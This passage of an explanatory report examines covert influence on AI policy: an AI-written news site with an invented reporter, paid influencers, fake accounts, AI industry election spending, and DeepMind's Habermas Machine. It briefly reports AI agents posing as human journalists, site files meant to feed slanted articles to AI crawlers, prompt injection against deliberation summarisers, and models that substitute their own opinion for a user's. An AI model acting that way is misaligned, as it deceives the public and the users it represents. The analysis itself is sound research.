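Johnston also ran the articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 69% as fully AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written and three articles as human work. Johnston writes that Pangram credibly claims a near-zero rate of mistaking human writing for AI writing, but cites no independent test.

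Pangram's exact false-positive rate hardly matters for the archive as a whole. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of human writing would flag only about nine of 94 human-written articles, and Pangram flagged 91. Its errors might not be independent, since a formulaic house style could mislead it repeatedly, but the code supports the same conclusion. The "partly AI-written" group is more ambiguous because it could include articles that a person wrote and then polished with software.

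A single result is much weaker evidence. Pangram classified Chen's email as fully AI-written, but real reporters also use AI to draft emails, so even a correct result would not show that Chen was invented.

### Who was behind Acutus

The evidence about the site's backers is less direct. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote one and reposted another. One Acutus article quoted Hynes, and several others favoured the interests of Novus's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the super PAC's stated goals include opposing AI regulation by the states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,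 is one of the super PAC's main donors.

About 15% of the articles covered AI, and they tended to criticise states that regulate it. Johnston infers that Leading the Future may have been using the site to spread its views. But Hynes's firm did not necessarily run the site just because its articles were shared, and a client list is not evidence of what Novus did for Targeted Victory. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

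In its reply, Leading the Future confirmed part of the story. The newsletter Obsolete quotes the super PAC as saying that it had not known of Acutus and did not use it, but it added, "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge." The super PAC said it had ended the vendor's engagement, but did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for.

OpenAI did not answer Landymore before publication. On 1 June the company distanced itself from the super PAC without mentioning Acutus. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman's involvement is personal, and that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". It adds that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and should not use astroturfing (disguising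 a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people).

Some evidence suggests that the separation is not so clean. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's advocacy arm, Build American AI, named OpenAI in a text message as one of four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny this. Days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. Obsolete describes two accounts that Johnston and Lorenz connected to the group. One mocked "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and the other posed as a doomer and posted violent imagery. A fake doomer like this can make real ones look dangerous. Still, nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew about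 Acutus.

### Influencers and tracked links

Acutus had hardly any readers, but a sponsor can reach more people by paying those who already have an audience. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who were likely paid to promote articles about AI. Their posts belonged to at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year, and most showed no sign of sponsorship. One post was disclosed as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

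Philip Dowdell's investigation relied on the links in the posts. Clicking a link usually sent the reader through an intermediate address, which recorded the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Many of the final web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. Urban Legend is a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or other action, according to earlier reporting by *WIRED*. Such a firm has to count each influencer's clicks, so a tracked link is a good sign of a paid arrangement. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, mostly on subjects other than AI.

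Dowdell had no payment records, however, and Urban Legend declined to comment. An influencer could have posted a tracked link without earning anything. The links identify the marketing firm but not its clients, so Dowdell could only infer who wanted each article promoted from its argument and where it appeared. Dowdell's method would miss campaigns that used other links, and nobody knows how many readers changed their minds.

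The articles served a range of companies. Most often, they attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's policy on AI chips, including sales to China by the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the rest opposed regulation or supported the industry in other ways, and only three urged caution about AI. The campaigns as a whole therefore leaned towards light regulation, even though they attacked two of the largest developers.

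In a separate campaign, according to Obsolete, Lorenz was offered money to spread Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI, and reported on the campaign for *WIRED* in May. Marketing agencies were proposing deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video.

### Fabricated comments in Ohio

Hidden sponsors can also mislead officials directly. American public bodies often invite written comments before making decisions. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several American communities have received large numbers of apparently fake comments opposing renewable energy and promoting fossil fuels. In Ohio, advocates for clean energy and good government complain that regulators have done little to stop comments submitted under the names of people who never authorised them or do not exist. The same thing could happen in a consultation on AI law, and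 either a person or a machine could fabricate the comments.

Suppose 400 real residents comment on a proposed solar farm, 240 in favour and 160 against. If someone then submits 300 fabricated objections, support appears to fall from 60% to 34%, and a regulator would think most residents oppose the project, even though most of the real commenters support it.

A careful official would look for good arguments instead of counting the comments on each side, since a consultation is not a vote. Comments also serve as testimony, as when a farmer writes that a similar project flooded a field. If the farmer is invented, the official can't ask follow-up questions about the flood.

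Members of Congress may also be misjudging who holds a view, though in a different way. Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, who says that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants." If OpenAI's account of the relationship is true, those offices are attributing to the company the opinions of a group it does not control.

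### Why it matters who is speaking

Deliberation is supposed to test arguments, so a speaker's identity arguably shouldn't matter. One of Fishkin's criteria for good discussion is that people consider arguments equally, whoever makes them. Anonymous political writing has a respectable history. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the proposed US constitution in newspapers under the name "Publius". Anonymity can also protect people who would suffer for speaking openly.

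But readers of "Publius" knew that they were reading a pseudonymous advocate of the constitution. Acutus withheld its operators' names and also described itself as independent, which gave readers a false reason to trust it. Readers can judge an argument themselves, but they can rarely check every fact behind it or find out what an article leaves out, so the information they need for deliberation includes whether the writer has a stake in the matter. The British experiment on chatbot notices suggests that this knowledge makes a practical difference, since people who knew the chatbot's aim were harder to persuade.

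Hidden sponsorship also damages equal standing in the debate. A company that publishes an article under its own name is one participant, but if it secretly pays for the same argument to appear on a news site and in the posts of dozens of influencers, it seems to be many independent participants who agree. Citizens without such a budget can't do the same.

Acutus may also have threatened freedom from coercion. John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. An ordinary newspaper could fairly report and criticise that remark, but Acutus also named the clients of Sherman's video production firm and reported asking each whether it would keep working with the firm. The clients could not tell who was really asking, and other critics of the industry might reasonably fear for their own income.

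Articles written by people could cause all of these harms too. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists* describes RuntimeWire, an AI-driven publication that was first to report a major story about OpenAI models hacking into another company. EU law now requires AI-written text to be labeled in some cases, but readers of Acutus would not have learned anything about its sponsors from such a label.

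### Whether such efforts are old, small and easily exposed

One could object that these attempts reached few people and that investigators caught them. Covert publicity also predates AI. In 2010, Hynes and other Republican operatives co-founded a news outlet in New Hampshire that also faced doubts about its independence. AI has mainly made such an outlet cheaper to run, since a site can now publish almost daily without employing reporters.

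Acutus was indeed small. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* calls it a dismal failure, with almost no traffic and no new articles after the exposure. But it may not have been intended only for human visitors. Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers, and Johnston found files on the site that invited AI companies' software to read it and described it as independent journalism. A chatbot that drew on those articles could repeat their claims to people who had never heard of Acutus, although nobody has shown this happened.

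Such efforts can be hard to expose. Acutus's operators left their code in the open and had their invented reporter write to the industry's critics, yet two months passed between the email to PauseAI and Johnston's article. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, also from November 2026, describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts that had sided with Nvidia in the dispute over chip exports for about a year. They posted thousands of times and insulted members of Congress who criticised the sales. Johnston traced them to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it was trying to identify the source but had not succeeded, so the public learned the accounts were probably fake but not who had paid for them. Any list of failed campaigns also omits those nobody has detected.

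Exposing such efforts also depends on a few investigators with views of their own. The Midas Project produced all three Model Republic investigations, and it campaigns on the subject it investigates. A reader who commented on the Acutus article reasonably asked its author to disclose who funds the work. The Midas Project published the data behind the influencer investigation, so others can check at least that one without trusting the group's motives.

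Even exposing fake accounts can mislead people about public opinion. In June 2026 OpenAI banned a network, probably Chinese, that had posed as Americans on X and argued that data centres raise household electricity bills. OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had shifted opinion or meaningfully reached anyone outside the network, according to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026). A national survey that summer found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in March. A legislator who heard only about the fake accounts might dismiss this opposition as the result of foreign propaganda, and so misjudge the public as badly as one who believed the accounts were real.

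## AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

Leading the Future, whose vendor apparently used the AI-written news site, was one of two networks that spent AI industry money on the November 2026 US midterm elections. Both work mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, so their influence is easier to trace than a fake reporter's emails. Their influence also works differently, because much of the money was not spent on changing people's minds about AI.

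### What the two networks want

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its launch statement, in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists supporters including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the search company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group promised to support candidates of either party who shared its agenda and to oppose those who did not.

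The network wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. A developer can't easily build a different model for each state, so the argument for a single framework has some force. But a strict national law would also be uniform, so the argument doesn't support light regulation.

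Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched some months later to counter Leading the Future. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-profit allied with the network's super PACs. In February Anthropic (2026) said the money would support transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. By July Anthropic (2026) was asking for more, including independent evaluation, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a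 serious risk of catastrophe.

Neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, this condition became public only in April, when a reporter asked whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, several news organisations had assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertising, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them. Politicians may therefore have thought that Public First had more money for elections than it did.

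The gifts could still help with elections indirectly. A non-profit of this type may spend money on candidates if this is not its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. So every $10 million of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on education could, in principle, let it spend nearly $10 million of other donors' money on elections. It can also be hard to distinguish education from electioneering. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to urge him to support AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell viewers how to vote, so it doesn't necessarily count as political activity.

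Anthropic says its proposals would increase scrutiny of companies like itself. That is true of audits and penalties, but export controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors, and a company that already tests its models heavily may spend less on compulsory tests than its rivals. The proposals may still be good. But the donors to both networks make their money from AI, so the contest between them does little to give citizens without such wealth equal standing.

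### The Bores primary

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. As a state legislator, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Together, these figures slightly exceed Sledge's total, perhaps because the two counts cover different periods. Although Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

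Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores on a subject unrelated to the RAISE Act, so voters would have learned nothing about the act from them. *The Influence Machine* quotes the advertisements as accusing him of "enabling ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir.

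The attack may still have drawn attention to AI. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Journalists covering the primary had to explain that AI regulation was the reason for such heavy spending.

### The general election

The networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and its network still had $34 million in cash. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become.

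Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress.

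Some totals for AI spending include money from cryptocurrency companies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a combined figure of $250 million, of which crypto super PACs spent $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which agrees with the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan reports from White's tracker. The two industries are easy to confuse because Andreessen Horowitz also funds Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, according to The Intercept (2026). The most expensive defeat of the year was the crypto industry's $64 million attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

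Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts AI money alone at more than $180 million, but it counts donations rather than spending. The total includes gifts to non-profits as well as super PACs, so some of the money may never have gone into a campaign.

### What the advertisements discussed

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. The advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that told voters in Utah they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

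The network can do this because it funds separate super PACs for each party. It gave $20 million to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Public First has a similar structure, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Koltai found that its advertisements also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. According to News Times (2026), the two networks mostly avoided competing in the same races, with the Bores primary as the main exception. Voters in most districts therefore did not hear one network respond to the other.

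Viewers cannot tell from a name such as "Think Big" that the money comes from AI investors. They would have to look up the super PAC's filings, find Leading the Future there, and then look up its donors. It is harder to find out who made the advertisements. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies whose addresses are mail centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The group alleges that this improperly hides the firms that did the work.

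### Deciding AI policy without debating it

Unlike a persuasive chatbot or a covert news site, an advertisement about immigration can change AI policy without making any claims about AI that somebody could answer. Suppose 65,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want stricter rules for AI. Two candidates are tied at 50,000 votes each, and only the first would vote for stricter rules. An AI super PAC runs an advertisement about immigration that moves 1,500 voters from the first candidate to the second, who wins by 51,500 to 48,500. The district's representative will therefore not vote for stricter rules, although 65,000 voters still want them.

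A researcher who measured attitudes on AI in this district would find no shift. The harm is that a decision about AI has been made without anyone having to give the public a reason for it, which Cohen's ideal procedure rules out. The donors have reasons for wanting light rules, but those reasons never reach the voters, who have their own reasons for caring about immigration. The winner can also claim a mandate on AI that voters did not mean to give.

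Defenders of such spending can reply that every election combines many issues. Voters may reasonably care more about immigration than about AI, and trade unions and churches also support candidates for reasons that don't appear in their advertisements. If the claims about immigration are true, voters have received relevant information, whatever the donor's motive. This argument is a good defence of any single advertisement but a weaker one of the whole campaign, because donors choose which candidates benefit from such information based on the candidates' views on AI.

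Opponents can correct the problem by telling voters where the money comes from. An advertisement in North Carolina's 1st District attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout over her backing from an AI super PAC, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026). But this works only if the opponent finds out in time, can afford to reply, and does not depend on similar money.

### What Americans think of AI

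In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 10% said AI was having a positive impact on society in a May 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life.

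These polls show discontent more clearly than support for particular laws. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs, children or electricity bills and have no opinion on safety audits. The same person could even accept Leading the Future's demand for a single national law, if it were strict. The polls do suggest that the industry would be unlikely to win an open argument for light regulation, which may explain why its advertisements discussed other subjects.

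Candidates were less reluctant to discuss the industry. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, found messages about holding those companies accountable in 136 federal and governors' races. It says Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. Democratic campaigns used such messages more than four times as often as Republican ones. Many of the advertisements had little to do with laws on AI models, because the group's search terms included "data center", "surveillance" and "kids online". They still show that the industry's money did not keep criticism of the industry out of the campaign.

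### Whether the money failed

The obvious reading of the results is that the AI industry failed to capture the debate with its money. The public remained hostile to the industry, candidates attacked it, and it lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If this reading is right, the elections are good evidence against lock-in, because voters noticed an attempt to tilt policy and resisted it.

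However, the candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Stan reports, from a tally of the closest races, that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First's Republicans supported stronger safeguards, so they should have done better if voters were mainly punishing opponents of regulation. A general swing to the Democrats explains the pattern more simply. In safe seats, White reports that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won every race. The money did not cause those victories, but the winners will vote on AI law and may remember who supported them.

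Another interpretation is that the money works by scaring legislators rather than by swaying voters. A super PAC doesn't have to defeat many people if one expensive attack persuades the rest to avoid the subject. This would explain why Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to keep Bores out of Congress even though the eventual winner also favoured AI safety. White thinks much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress has come from this kind of fear.

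The threat is greatest when few legislators support a bill, so its first sponsors are most at risk. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. The network could afford to attack a lone congressional sponsor of a strict AI law, but if 50 members sponsored it, the network could attack only two of them on that scale, and each would face a 1 in 25 chance of being a target.

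The main weakness of the second reading is that fear is hard to observe. *The Influence Machine* repeats a claim that advisers have told members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions, but its source is another writer who quoted unnamed policy contacts. A legislator who stays silent about AI may be afraid, undecided, busy, or sincerely opposed to regulation. Researchers could compare retiring members with similar colleagues seeking re-election. If the retiring members were much more willing to sponsor strict laws, fear would be a likely explanation.

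The election results should also have made the threat less frightening, and Public First has tried to offset it by rewarding legislators who take the risk. Its allied non-profit announced a $15 million campaign to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. This may free some legislators to say what they think, but it also makes them dependent on a different group of donors.

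The money seems to have failed to change what voters think of AI, but it may still have made legislators afraid to propose some laws. The evidence that it failed to sway voters is much stronger than the evidence that it scared legislators, though only legislators' fear would help explain a gap between public opinion and the law.

### Influence through investment

Even if the law banned all campaign spending, AI companies would have some power over lawmakers, which political scientists call structural power. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in democracies because governments need private companies to invest and create jobs. Officials who expect a rule to drive investment away may weaken it before any lobbyist asks them to.

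Suppose a state is considering an AI audit law and hopes to attract a data centre that would pay $50 million a year in taxes. If officials think there is a 30% chance that the law would send the company elsewhere, its expected cost is $15 million a year. They will drop the law if they value its benefits at $10 million a year, even though the company has said nothing and might have stayed. If Congress passed the same law for every state, the chance of losing the data centre might fall to 5% and the expected cost to $2.5 million a year, so the law would be worthwhile.

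A strict national framework would therefore weaken this kind of power, because companies could no longer play one state off against another, though they could still threaten to leave the country. A light national framework that overrode state laws would strengthen it, because states willing to bear the cost of stricter rules could no longer impose them.

Public deliberation can reasonably take account of a rule's effect on investment, since people who might lose their jobs have a good reason to object. But a company that predicts job losses also decides whether they happen. Officials can treat an economist's prediction as evidence, while the employer's may also be a threat, and they often cannot tell the difference.

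The best objection is that governments and voters do turn investment away. Majorities rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure in November, and Snohomish County's council had paused their development in June. Structural power evidently has limits when the harms are local and easy to see. But data centres employ relatively few people once built, so refusing one is easier than passing a law that might slow the whole industry. The ballot measures are therefore weaker evidence of how Congress would treat such a law.

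### If citizens' labour matters less

Governments also depend on ordinary people, who pay taxes on their wages, work in government offices, serve in the army, and can go on strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence helps keep states responsive to their citizens, and that AI could remove it. If AI systems did most of the work, a strike would do little damage and most tax revenue might come from a few companies. A government could then ignore its citizens at less risk to itself, while offending the companies would become riskier.

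The argument is more about whether public opinion has any effect than about persuasion. Citizens might be well informed, free from manipulation and nearly unanimous, and still be unable to make anyone act on their conclusions. That would be lock-in, even though they could see the problem clearly. There would also be a deadline for making rules for AI, since the public would have more power to make them before the public's labour lost value than afterwards.

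But the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Governments that live on oil revenue also need less from their citizens' labour. Many of these countries are autocracies, but Norway is a democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make them less democratic.

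These comparisons suggest that the loss of leverage is far from inevitable, but they are only partly similar to this case. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. Pensioners live among workers who could strike on their behalf. No country has yet had to keep its government responsive when that government needed hardly anybody's labour.

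## AI as the mediator of a deliberation: the Habermas Machine

Most of the AI systems described so far influence people's opinions from outside an organised deliberation, but Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built one to run part of the deliberation itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for his idea that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system takes written opinions from a small group and drafts a statement that all the members might endorse. If it worked for large groups, far more people could deliberate about AI rules than a citizens' assembly has room for, but they would be using a system made by one of the companies those rules would bind.

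### How the system works

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
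5. The system repeats this simulated election to produce several winning drafts. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
6. The members privately criticise the statement, the system drafts revisions, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the best first statement and the best revision.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins, and the rule can also pick a winner when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Near-copies of a draft don't split its vote, which is useful because a language model may write several similar drafts.

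As an invented example, suppose three people discuss whether developers should need a licence to release a powerful AI model. Ana wants licences for all such models, Ben wants none, and Chloe wants them only for the most capable models. Draft A proposes licences for all powerful models, with a quick procedure for small firms. Draft B proposes licences for the most capable models and published safety tests for the rest. The reward model predicts how strongly each person would agree with each draft, from 0 to 1:

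| Person | Draft A | Draft B | Predicted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |
| Chloe | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |

Draft B wins two votes to one. If Ana then objects that companies would design their own safety tests, the revision might require independent tests.

A different rule could have chosen Draft A, which has the higher average score (0.6, compared with 0.5) because Ana likes it so much. The result also depends on the predictions, so if Chloe really prefers Draft A, it should have won. Members can correct some errors when they rank the winning drafts themselves, but they never see the drafts that lost the simulated election.

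### What the experiments found

The designers tested the system in 2023 on adults in the UK, 5,734 in all, most of whom they recruited through a crowdsourcing website.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training, and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20% longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

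The machine led 56% to 44% over briefly trained amateurs, which does not show that it is better than a professional facilitator. Tessler and colleagues think its speed matters more, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes.

After members criticised a statement, they preferred the revised version about two thirds of the time. In a further experiment, revisions that took account of the criticisms did better than revisions that ignored them, so the criticism did improve the statements, and people weren't just favouring the text they had spent more effort on.

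The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. The gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. A population split 60 to 40 would shift to 64 to 36, with four people in every hundred changing sides.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. But they didn't discuss the opinions, so this experiment does not compare the machine with an ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

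To study how minority opinions were treated, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Members' own opinions nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than away from it, and the minority tended to shrink.

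In April and May 2023 the designers held what they call a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises selection by lot, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions, without the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Agreement rose again. The share who wanted fewer people in prison grew from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

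Separate groups thus moved in the same direction on some questions, either because the same arguments persuaded them or because the same model influenced them all. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the changes in opinion (p = 0.15). This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the estimate was in the direction of some influence. The test might also miss bias in which arguments the statements included, because it placed views only on a scale from agreement to disagreement.

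### Later tests and rival systems

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) points out that only the design team had tested the machine itself. Tests of other models that summarise opinions have been less encouraging about minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that they systematically underrepresented minority views. The scores came from another AI model, whose ratings matched people's only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48). The 18 models also summarised in one step, without the simulated election and criticism stage that may protect minorities in the Habermas Machine.

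Participants can also attack a summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which someone submits an "opinion" written to manipulate the model, for example into amplifying one view or erasing another. A detector combined with further training greatly reduced the damage, but better detectors might lead to subtler attacks.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes one rival system, Generative Social Choice, which produces a short list of statements instead of a single one, so that any large enough group of like-minded people gets its own. In one trial, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally.

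On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents learn users' views through interviews and then deliberate for them while they are away. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions the agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that an agent may contribute the model's opinion instead of the user's.

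### Uses in real deliberations

Governments mostly give AI the simpler job of sorting and summarising comments. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) cites Engaged California, a state programme whose first subject was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question.

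AI can also manage the conversation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the Habermas Machine's designers, reports that participants rated discussions run by an automated moderator on Stanford's Deliberative Polling platform as highly as those run by people. A moderator that manages speaking turns has less power over the result than one that writes the group's conclusions.

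*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot, tested in a German town, that answered assembly members' questions using only material from the assembly's experts. Members who use such a chatbot have less need to ask a commercial one at home. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes an experiment in Finland in spring 2026 in which about 400 students deliberated about AI in universities. The experiment varied the use of AI for learning separately from its use for combining viewpoints, which makes it possible to distinguish their effects.

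### Whether people who never talk are deliberating

Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the purpose of deliberation. The machine fails if it finds no statement that people will endorse, but a debate that ends in clear disagreement may have been a good one. Habermas required people to be open to agreement but did not expect them to reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection by Volpe.

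The designers reply that common ground need not mean consensus. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives people a topic for their next meeting. This answers only part of the objection, because the system selects statements for how well people will endorse them, and people may endorse a vague sentence more readily than an exact account of their disagreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that large groups might get short, bland statements.

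The lack of exchange between members is harder to defend. Members give their reasons only to the machine, and the others learn of those reasons only if they appear in the statement. Nobody has to answer another member's objection. Palomo Hernández concludes that this is not deliberation. The designers answer that privacy lets people be candid, and that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They concede that the process may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person.

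By Cohen's standard of reasoned agreement, the procedure is closer to a careful vote on texts than to full deliberation, but it could still be a useful step in an assembly whose members also talk. AI can also assist direct conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted in groups of three or four, and some received AI suggestions as they wrote.

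### Who chooses the agenda and the meaning of fairness

For the experiments, a language model wrote 10,000 questions based on 175 examples from the designers. The designers reviewed the questions and kept about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects that a political community should control its own agenda, but acknowledges that the tool could work with questions that participants choose.

Choosing the tool's voting rule means deciding what counts as fair, as the choice between Drafts A and B illustrates. A human mediator's sense of fairness is much harder to inspect than an explicit rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues see an explicit rule as an advantage because people can inspect it and could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight.

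But even a fair voting rule can only choose among the 16 drafts. If none of them proposes a ban, a ban cannot win, and the designers did nothing to ensure variety beyond excluding exact duplicates. The reward model may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence even though the rule counts every vote equally.

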